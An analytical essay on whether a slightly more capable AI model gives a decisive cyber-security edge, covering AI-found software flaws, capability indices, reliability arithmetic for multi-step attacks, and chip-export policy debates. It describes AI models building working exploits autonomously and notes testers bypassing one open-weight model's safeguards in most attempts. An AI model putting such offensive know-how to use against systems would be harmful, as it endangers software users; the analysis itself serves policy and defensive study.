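# Does a slightly better AI model give a decisive security advantage?

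## What a small lead is and how it could grow into a large one

AI models can search software for security flaws, and the strongest can turn those flaws into working attacks without human help. Suppose two rival governments with equal staff, budgets and computers search the same web browser for flaws, but one has a model a few months more advanced than the other's. That government may find slightly more flaws than its rival, or many times more. It may use the extra flaws to steal a few more files, or to take control of systems its rival cannot do without. The security value of a small lead in model quality depends on which of these happens.

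Something close to this case happened in 2026, with defenders ahead. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, by its account the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders of critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had anything similar. The head start lasted about five months, until the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model with comparable abilities that anyone can download. Anthropic's testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The 10,000 figure is Anthropic's own count of flaws found, and several more steps are needed before finding a flaw protects anyone.

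### From a flaw to harm, and from a flaw to safety

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that could let someone break its security. To do harm with one, an attacker has to find it and then build an exploit, which is a working means of using the flaw to achieve an effect, such as reading files on somebody else's computer. The last step is the intrusion, in which the attacker uses the exploit on a real target, gets past any other defences, and stays inside long enough to steal or damage something. Many flaws never lead to an intrusion. Some only make a program crash, and others are useless unless the attacker combines them with further flaws.

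The defender also begins by finding the flaw, but the next steps are different. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, because automated searches raise false alarms. Someone then has to write a fix that doesn't break the program, the software's maker has to release it, and users have to install it. A given computer becomes safer only when the fix is installed, and the finder usually doesn't control that step.

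A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know of or use before a fix exists, so the defender has had zero days to prepare. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in testing, GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI supplies only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, a heavily examined browser. These flaws would have been zero-days if an attacker had found and used them first.

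The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its reaching users, and it is dangerous because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model built working exploits for six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each and with no human input (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The exploits would have let an attacker steal files from a user who visited the resulting web page. The same approach did not work on Chrome, and the tests took place in an offline sandbox, so they do not show that the model could break into a defended organisation. They do show that an attacker with a lagging model can exploit flaws that somebody else discovered.

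### How to measure a lead

The simplest measure of a model's quality is its solve rate, the share of a set of tasks that it completes. Solve rates are easy to understand but hard to compare across tests, since a model that solves 60% of easy tasks may be less capable than one that solves 20% of difficult ones. A second measure is the length of the tasks a model can handle, based on how long they take a skilled human. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

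The third measure, and the most convenient one for talking about leads, is a combined index. Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary: Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Behind the index stands a logistic curve for each benchmark. In its standard form, a model with index score *C* has an expected solve rate of

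p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

where *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* its slope. A model whose score equals the difficulty solves half the tasks.

How much a small lead affects results depends on the slope and on how close the models are to the benchmark's difficulty. If two models are five points apart, one just below the difficulty and one just above, a slope of 0.2 means the weaker model solves 38% of the tasks and the stronger 62% (the slopes here are invented). With a slope of 0.6, the figures are 18% and 82%. But if both models are far above the difficulty, the same five points make little difference because both solve nearly everything. So we can't tell from one model being "slightly better" how much better its results will be on a particular kind of work.

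When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can manage. If that still holds, a model with an eight-point lead can manage tasks about three times as long.

A lead in points can also be expressed as time. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the trend; other fits give about 15. One point therefore represents three to four weeks of progress, and five points about four months. These conversions assume the usual pace of progress, so they can differ from the actual time between releases. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6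 Astra, which was only two months older.

The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI responded eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra, which matches Fable 5.2 on the index. The latest scores for the models just behind are from October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed them in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates scores, which moved them by about one point on average.

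| Model | Developer | ECI | Months of progress behind the leader, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | level with Fable 5.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 | about 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 | about 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 166 | about 7 |

Here a "lead" means how far the best model is ahead of a rival's, in index points or months of progress. A "slight lead" is up to about seven months, or eight points on the general index. This limit is based on the gap between closed and open-weight models, which has practical importance for security. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private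 and controls access. In AISI's tests, summarised in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a gap of six to seven months. Every gap in the table falls within the same range.

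Leads of this size are close to the smallest the index can detect. Epoch AI's trend data put Claude Fable 5, the June 2026 model, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans more than five months of progress. Direct comparisons of two models are somewhat more certain, presumably because errors common to both cancel out. Using the new method, Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower in October. The probability is only 72% that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score as Astra.

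A lead in general capability may also not carry over to finding security flaws. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. Finding flaws is closer to software engineering than to mathematics, so the general ranking could have misled anyone choosing a model for that work. For this reason, Epoch AI publishes a separate Cyber ECI, built partly from security benchmarks that the general index leaves out. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on it, and GLM-5.3 scored 160. If those 11 points amount to six or seven months, one cyber point is worth about two and a half weeks, and the general index's conversion from points to time would overstate the lead. This figure is rough because some of the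 cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

How people run a model also matters. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that on a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting, and that one setting lower, the top models tie at 62. The scaffold, which is the software around a model that divides up the work, supplies tools and checks results, can also change how well the model performs. A government with the second-best model may not be behind if it has a better scaffold or more money to spend on each search.

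### What "compound" and "decisive" mean

People who say that small leads compound may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who say a small lead compounds may mean compounding in discovery, where a small gap in model quality becomes a much larger gap in the number of flaws found and exploited. For example, a model five index points ahead might find twice as many usable flaws in a browser. But if both models find every flaw in a small, simple program, they end up level on that program, however far apart their index scores are.

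Compounding in outcomes means that a gap in the flaws each side has found becomes a larger gap in what each can do to the other. For example, one government might hold twelve working exploits and its rival ten. If any single exploit opens the target, both get in and the extra two add nothing. If only the extra two work against the one system that matters, a lead of a fifth means that only the first government gets in. The totals can also mislead because an attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not found or fixed. These flaws, the attacker's remainder, may be far fewer than the attacker's total.

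A small lead could grow by compounding over time. A developer with a better model could use it to help build the next one, perhaps by having it do part of the research, and so move further ahead of its rival. Bogaart and colleagues raise this possibility in connection with Fable 5.2, which scored above the trend, but they note that this is a single data point. This kind of compounding isn't specific to security, but it would matter there because a slight lead could become a large one.

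A better model could find twice as many software flaws without changing the result of any conflict. A lead could also widen every year without becoming decisive, if defenders repaired their software faster than anyone attacked it. For a slight lead to be decisive, a small difference between models has to produce a large difference in outcomes. Otherwise the lead has to become large first.

A security advantage is decisive if it is large enough to impose an outcome on a rival who cannot prevent it or retaliate effectively. A single intrusion is rarely enough. A government that reads a rival ministry's files gains information, perhaps of great value, but the rival can still refuse its demands, repair the breach and retaliate with sanctions, weapons or intrusions of its own. Disabling the rival's power supply for a night would do more damage, though the rival could still respond in the same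 ways. Defence alone is also not decisive, because a country whose software nobody can break is safe from one kind of attack but cannot impose outcomes on others just by being safe.

There are three views on how much a slight lead matters. The first is that small leads compound, because the side with the slightly better model finds and exploits enough additional flaws to get far ahead of its rival. The second is that small leads make little difference, because money, skill, scaffolds and existing defences matter more than a few months of model progress. The third is that a lead is useful only because it gives its holder some months to fix flaws before a rival's model is good enough to find them.

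## The case that small leads compound

There are three arguments that small leads compound. The first is about flaws that a defender's model misses, the second is about attacks that need many steps, and the third is about running many copies of a model at once. Any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

### The flaws a defender misses

Suppose a government uses its AI model to search all the software it depends on, and fixes every flaw the model finds. A rival that then searches the same software with the same model, or a weaker one, will find nothing it can use. But a rival with a slightly better model will find a few usable flaws that the government left unfixed because its own model could not detect them.

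The better model may find hardly more flaws than the weaker one, but an attacker needs only flaws that the defender has missed, and one may be enough to get into a system. Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, applies the same reasoning to both sides in the Financial Times article *China's own Mythos is coming*. An attacker with the better model could exploit flaws nobody else knows about, while a defender who gets that model first can fix them before anyone uses them. He adds that defenders have to repeat this work with every new model release, so software that is safe from this year's models may not be safe from next year's.

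Some evidence suggests that a better model finds flaws in software that others have already searched. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Dwarkesh Patel cites Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers set out to avoid such flaws, and one was 27 years old. But human experts and older tools did the earlier searches, so we can't tell from these results how much a slightly better model would find after a slightly weaker one had searched.

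The argument also depends on two conditions. First, the better model must find every flaw the weaker one finds, and more (nested discovery). If the two models find largely different flaws, even an attacker with the weaker model has some left to use, so a small lead no longer determines whether an attacker has any. Second, the defender must have fixed the flaws it found. If a government has left many known flaws unrepaired, weaker rivals can exploit them too, and a small lead adds little. The argument is therefore strongest for the best-defended systems, which may also be the ones a rival most wants to reach in a conflict.

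### Long attacks reward small gains in reliability

An intrusion usually takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin it. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, if the steps are independent, and if a single failure ends the attempt, then the model completes all *n* steps with probability

P = p^n

The table shows how a model's chance of completing a 32-step attack changes with its reliability at each step. The simulated network intrusion discussed in the section on how steeply results rise with model quality is also 32 steps long. The last column gives the number of steps at which the model's chance of success falls to one half.

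| Success per step | Failure per step | Success over 32 steps | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19% | about 14 steps |
| 97% | 3% | 38% | about 23 steps |
| 98% | 2% | 52% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 1% | 72% | about 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 85% | about 138 steps |

A model that succeeds 99% of the time on each step completes the whole attack almost twice as often as one that succeeds 97% of the time, though the two look nearly equally good on single steps.

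Halving a model's failure rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can complete half the time. If the model succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, it completes *n* steps with probability p^n, which equals one half when n = ln(0.5) / ln(p). When the failure rate *e* = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −e, so *n* is about 0.69 divided by *e*. Cutting *e* from 2% to 1% therefore raises *n* from 34 steps to 69, and cutting it to 0.5% raises *n* to 138.

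A lead of eight points on Epoch AI's index, the largest that counts as slight here, corresponds to handling tasks about three times as long. Under the formula, a model with that lead fails a third as often at each step, for example 1% of the time where its rival fails 3%. By this rough estimate, the lead could raise the success rate on a 32-step attack from 38% to 72%, if the general index carries over to hacking and the steps are of similar size.

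The benefit of a small lead depends on how many steps the attack takes. Over five steps, the same two models succeed 86% and 95% of the time, so the lead hardly matters. Over 100 steps, they succeed 5% and 37% of the time, a nearly eightfold difference. Over 500 steps, even the better model succeeds less than 1% of the time. A small lead is most useful for attacks that are hard for the weaker model but that the stronger one can still complete.

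### Testing the formula on real models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests with short tasks understate progress. Gains in single-step accuracy may shrink while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

They then tested how long models could carry out a simple task. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so any mistake was in execution.

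All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Of the models that started near perfect, larger ones lasted much longer than smaller ones, which supports the claim that small differences on single steps grow over long tasks.

But the results also contradict the formula's assumption of constant accuracy. A model with a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns averages about 95.5% accuracy per turn, well below the near-perfect score it started with. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the more errors it made at turn 100. Larger models still had this problem, although the very large ones stayed close to perfect when their history was error-free.

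The effect of earlier errors on later accuracy matters less for the formula than it first appears, because in the formula the first error ends the attempt. It does affect a model's chance of recovering from an error. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps the best models of 2025 could carry out in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5 would need about 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude Sonnet 4 about 99.95%. A difference of about 0.04 percentage points would then account for a fivefold difference in the number of steps.

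Adding numbers is very different from breaking into a network, where an attacker has to choose among many possible actions and the plan may be wrong. The researchers describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The experiment shows that tiny gaps in reliability can produce large gaps in task length, but not how large the gaps in hacking are.

### Do failures pile up at a steady rate?

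METR's tests of agents, which are AI models that use tools and act over many steps, provide data on more realistic work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord called the evidence for a constant failure rate only suggestive.

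He later changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes newer analyses that fit METR's data with a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, *s* sets the scale, and κ controls whether the failure rate changes. If κ is 1, the rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. One analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for humans, and Ord now thinks that agents' failure rates probably decline.

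An earlier result supports the same conclusion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. A constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter, while values of κ between roughly 0.6 and 0.8 reproduce the reported gap.

However, the curve could fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. If some tasks are easy and others hard, agents fail the hard ones early, and the runs that last longest are mostly on easy tasks. The overall failure rate then falls even if the rate within each task is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that time-horizon data cannot separate the two explanations, and that researchers would have to run the same task repeatedly to do so.

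Which explanation is right makes little difference to the compounding argument, because a modest gain in reliability produces a large gain in task length either way. If tasks simply differ in difficulty, halving the failure rate on all of them doubles the length of task an agent can complete with 50% success. If the failure rate really falls during a task, with κ at 0.7, halving it throughout multiplies that length by about 2.7.

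### Can agents repair their mistakes?

The formula is also too pessimistic because it treats every mistake as fatal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls p^n only a baseline, because an agent that notices an error may be able to correct it. But the same paper cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

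*ReflectPO* (2026) reports how often one small model, Qwen3-8B, made and corrected errors, as judged by a stronger model. On two tests of multi-step tasks, 79% and 96% of its runs contained errors. The model recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected all its errors in only 14% of the runs that contained any. If a model that fails 3% of steps repaired 19% of those failures, its chance of completing the 32-step attack would rise from 38% to about 45%. Repairing half of them would raise it to 62%.

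When models repair their own errors, the gap between them can widen or narrow, depending on which repairs a larger share. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes a comparison in which the weaker model did. GPT-3.5, which answered 66% of questions correctly, fixed 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed 16.7%, perhaps because its few errors were harder to spot. Repair narrowed the gap only slightly, from 5.7 times as many errors for GPT-3.5 to about five times as many. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about today's leading models.

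Hacking differs from answering questions because the target often provides feedback. When a command returns an error, an agent can try something else. That should help both models, and it weakens the case for treating each step as a single chance. But a failed attempt inside a network may alert the defender, who can then shut the attacker out for good. The 32-step figures are therefore a poor forecast of any real attack. Small differences in reliability still matter more as attacks get longer, unless the weaker model is much better at repairing its mistakes.

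### Many copies at once

An AI model is software, so the side that has it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Those copies can search many programs for flaws at once or attack many organisations before any of them can warn the others. A slight advantage on one target may then become a large advantage in the number of targets reached.

Patel put this argument to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They were discussing US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which Huang wants to relax. Patel said he did not know whether selling the chips was a good idea, but that he liked to play devil's advocate with his guests.

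He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. He argued that China might eventually train a model like Mythos Preview, but that American companies had done it first because they had more computing power, and that they could use the head start to repair their software. The number of copies also mattered, because a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand.

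Huang agreed that the United States should be first and should have more computing power. But he called Patel's argument extreme because it worked only if China had no computing power at all. According to Huang, Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a fairly ordinary amount of fairly ordinary hardware, and China had plenty of such hardware. He said China had enough energy to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and already had more than enough computing power for the attacks Patel feared. Patel replied that any additional computing power would help China train a better model and run more copies of it, and that he was not claiming there was a threshold.

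Whether Huang or Patel is right depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker stealing files from one ministry needs enough copies of the model to find a way in, and more copies add little after that, which fits Huang's view. An attacker trying to break into thousands of organisations before they install a fix can use every additional copy, as Patel argued. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* agrees with Patel that more computing power never stops being useful to armed forces, though it also expects a first-mover advantage in software to be short-lived.

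Huang has an obvious commercial interest, since Nvidia makes the chips. ChinaTalk judges that only Nvidia and its competitor AMD gain commercially from AI chip exports to China. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi, who discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, thinks that Patel mostly believed the case he was making and that Huang was mainly defending Nvidia's sales.

But the difference between a thousand hackers and a million comes from computing power, and would exist even if both sides had the same model. Suppose two attackers each try the 32-step attack once on 1,000 organisations. The one with 97% reliability per step gets into about 380, and the one with 99% gets into about 720. If the second attacker also has enough computing power to target ten times as many organisations, it gets into about 7,200. The better model roughly doubles the number of break-ins,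 and the extra computing power multiplies it by ten.

Computing power can also make up for a weaker model. If the weaker attacker gets three independent attempts at each target and nobody notices the failures, its success rate rises from 38% to 76%, slightly above the stronger attacker's rate for a single attempt. But in the adding task, Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among many answers from a weaker model did not make it as reliable as a larger one. Repeated attempts help an attacker more, because it needs only one to work and can usually tell when one has. More computers therefore strengthen a small lead if the side with the better model has them, but can cancel it if the rival does.

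### The policy case for a longer lead

Several American policy advocates want the United States to extend its lead over China. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote in the Financial Times that AI models had become the "decisive offensive and defensive tools in cyber space". He estimated the lead at about seven months and argued that stricter controls could extend it to 18 months or more. The government would have to stop all exports of AI chips to China, act against smuggling, and block Chinese access to American models, equipment for making advanced chips, and controlled chips available through cloud services.

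In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think America's AI lead over China could grow from about eight months to over two years. They say American companies have access to about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, and that tighter chip controls could raise this to well over a hundred times and add several months to the lead. Preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's, could add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate they cite. That would bring the lead to about fifteen months, so at least nine more would have to come from the chip controls and their other proposals, such as protecting American models from theft.

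Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case. It calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months and argues that an advantage in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage", especially as AI models do more of the research on their successors. The section on how long leads last examines that claim. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips and American models it wants to restrict, so its commercial interest is the opposite of Nvidia's. McGuire, Fist and Khan write from think tanks rather than companies that sell chips or models.

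Dmitri Alperovitch, the chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, goes further. In congressional testimony quoted in AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, he said that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes both this kind of claim and the idea that withholding computing power can preserve a lead. By its account, the gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three months despite controls on computing power.

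The advocates' targets also count against the claim that a slight lead is decisive. They want leads of at least 12 months because they consider seven or eight too short, and the main benefit they describe is time. McGuire wants banks, hospitals and power grids to have more months to repair their software before China has a comparable model. Fist and colleagues want time to build defences, along with more leverage in negotiations. These are reasons to prefer a long lead to a short one even if small differences between models never compound.

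## The case that small leads wash out

A lead of a few months may not matter much, even if the arithmetic of long attacks is right. Models' abilities are uneven, so the model that leads on a general index may be worse at the particular task an attacker or defender needs. A government with a slightly weaker model can also try more often, spend more on each attempt, or build a better scaffold. Huang made a similar argument about China's weaker chips.

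### Small models and Anthropic's best-known finds

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it highlighted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. The flaw let an outsider take full control of any machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found and exploited it without human help. Within two days, the security company AISLE replied that small, cheap models could detect the flaw too.

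In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, chief scientist at AISLE, describes how the company tested this. He gave eight models the one function (a self-contained block of code) that contained the flaw, explained where its input came from, and asked them to assess its security. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments used to measure what a model reads and writes.

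The models did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which is subtler. Of the eight, only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and only Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

AISLE also showed more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model in the FreeBSD test, got this right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other large models reported a flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, the best on OpenBSD, also got it wrong. Fort concludes that no single model is best at security work, and that a company's advantage comes from the system it builds around a model. Some of these results are old, since AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 now passes it.

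After AISLE published its results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in the original every time, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run. Three of the models called the code vulnerable in all six of their runs, including the three on repaired code, so their success on the original shows very little about their ability to detect the flaw.

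AISLE has a commercial interest in this result, and Anthropic has one in the opposite result. AISLE launched with a product that uses AI to find and repair flaws (AISLE, 2025), and The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* (2026) reports that the company advertises a newer scanner as ten times more cost-efficient than Mythos.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

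The main objection to AISLE's test is that someone had already found the relevant code for the models. FreeBSD's core has millions of lines of code, and AISLE gave the models only the few that mattered. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, an essay by a specialist in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), adds that AISLE's OpenBSD question pointed the models to the behaviour that causes the flaw.

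The security company Semgrep ran a test closer to a real search in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were leading closed models of the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the others were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model had eight tries per flaw, and no try produced a fully correct answer. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus identified the right function in seven tries, but only after naming a different problem. GPT-5.4 made that function its main finding in two tries and missed it in the other six.

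When Semgrep narrowed the question to a single function, the results came much closer to AISLE's. All three closed models identified the FreeBSD flaw in each of their eight tries, although two explained it more fully than the third. Semgrep concluded that no model found the right answer reliably even at this level, which is harsher than these results. On the OpenBSD function, Opus gave one complete answer and seven partial ones, while Gemini failed every time.

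Semgrep's test shows that searching a file is much harder than judging a function, but eight tries are too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model with a 10% chance of success per try would fail all eight 43% of the time. Anthropic reported finding the OpenBSD flaw over about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview, which cost under $20,000 in total. Semgrep's figures don't show what GPT-5.4 would have found in a thousand runs.

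AISLE answered the objection with a second experiment, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. His team wrote a simple scanner that gives every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model describes what the file does and where outside input enters, looks for flaws, then reviews each suspected flaw several times. During the review it can search the rest of the code, but it cannot run any code at any stage. The default model was GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest in OpenAI's range.

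The team ran the scanner over the 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, in ten hours. This scan, another of OpenBSD and all the related tests cost less than $100 in model fees. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. The team used coding assistants and its own judgement to examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated most likely, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a bug in the same part of the code as Anthropic's find. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity FreeBSD had not yet determined.

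The scanner also improved the models' judgement of repaired code. Six models given the file with Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm on the repaired version in one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b went from misjudging the repaired function every time when AISLE asked it directly to judging it correctly every time inside the scanner, though it now missed the real flaw in one of three runs.

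But the experiment shows the limits of cheap models. Fort expects that the scanner would miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE found with its full system, and he doesn't claim that it found the OpenBSD flaw. The $100 also leaves out the time experts spent writing the instructions and sorting through the results.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Vidoc, which also sells security services, thinks the necessary abilities are already public and that the hard part is turning them into a reliable process.

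### Schneier's reading

Many people heard about AISLE's test through *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier wrote that AISLE had replicated Anthropic's finds with older, cheaper models, but that finding a flaw is different from turning it into an attack. He thought defenders had an advantage for the moment, because an AI model can find flaws for repair more easily than it can find and exploit them. He expected that advantage to shrink as stronger models reached the public.

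A month later, Schneier went further in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), describing a smaller, cheaper model as needing more scaffolding but being "just as good". AISLE's results show only that small models can recognise one conspicuous flaw when someone points to it, and can find some other flaws when experts build a scanner around the models.

The next day, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier wrote that finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, the reverse of his April position. The two statements may be about different things, since in April he was comparing tasks for a model, while in May he had just pointed out that many systems never receive their fixes. His view on the value of a lead stayed the same. He still considered Mythos Preview very good at finding flaws, but not unique.

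*Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* reports that Schneier apparently advises AISLE, according to LinkedIn. If so, his endorsement is not independent evidence.

### What unevenness does to a lead

The ranking of the strongest models also changes from test to test. AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 did better on a set of shorter hacking puzzles.

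A larger comparison, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), covers one type of flaw, where a program lets one user open another user's records without checking permission. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four codebases. With only a standard prompt, newer models did not always find more of them. Claude Opus 4.7 found 23.5% of the flaws and its successor, Opus 4.8, found 14.3%. GLM-5.2 found 16.0% and GLM-5.3 found 11.7%.

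Mythos found only 20 of the 144, or 13.9%. That figure is hard to interpret because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own scaffold, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and scored it by a different method from the other models.

A government that can use several models can choose the best one for each job, even if none of them leads overall. For example, when Semgrep tested models on whole files in April, Qwen 3.6 Plus picked out the right OpenBSD function in all eight tries, usually as a secondary finding, and Opus 4.6 never did. On FreeBSD, Opus picked out the right function seven times and Qwen once.

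Unevenness can also help the stronger side. A slight lead on the general index could hide a large one on the task that matters most in a conflict. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* argues that this was true of Mythos Preview, which it describes as roughly level with GPT-5.5 on most security tasks but far ahead at discovering new flaws and building exploits for them. The section on how steeply results rise with model quality covers the tests behind that claim.

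### Trying more often

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw in one search. It misses with probability 1 − p, and if the searches are independent, it misses *k* times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of finding the flaw at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Five tries with a model that succeeds 2% of the time are about as likely to produce a success as one try with a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Extra tries don't help a model that has no chance of succeeding.

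| Number of tries | Model at 0% per try | Model at 2% per try | Model at 10% per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 0% | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 0% | 64% | 99% |
| 200 | 0% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The side with the better model can make more tries too, so the weaker side doesn't catch up just by trying more often. The table shows a wider gap between their chances of success at five tries each than at one. The gap closes only when both sides try so many times that both are almost certain to succeed. For a 90% chance of finding the flaw, the stronger model needs 22 tries and the weaker one needs 114. The ratio is roughly five to one for any other target too.

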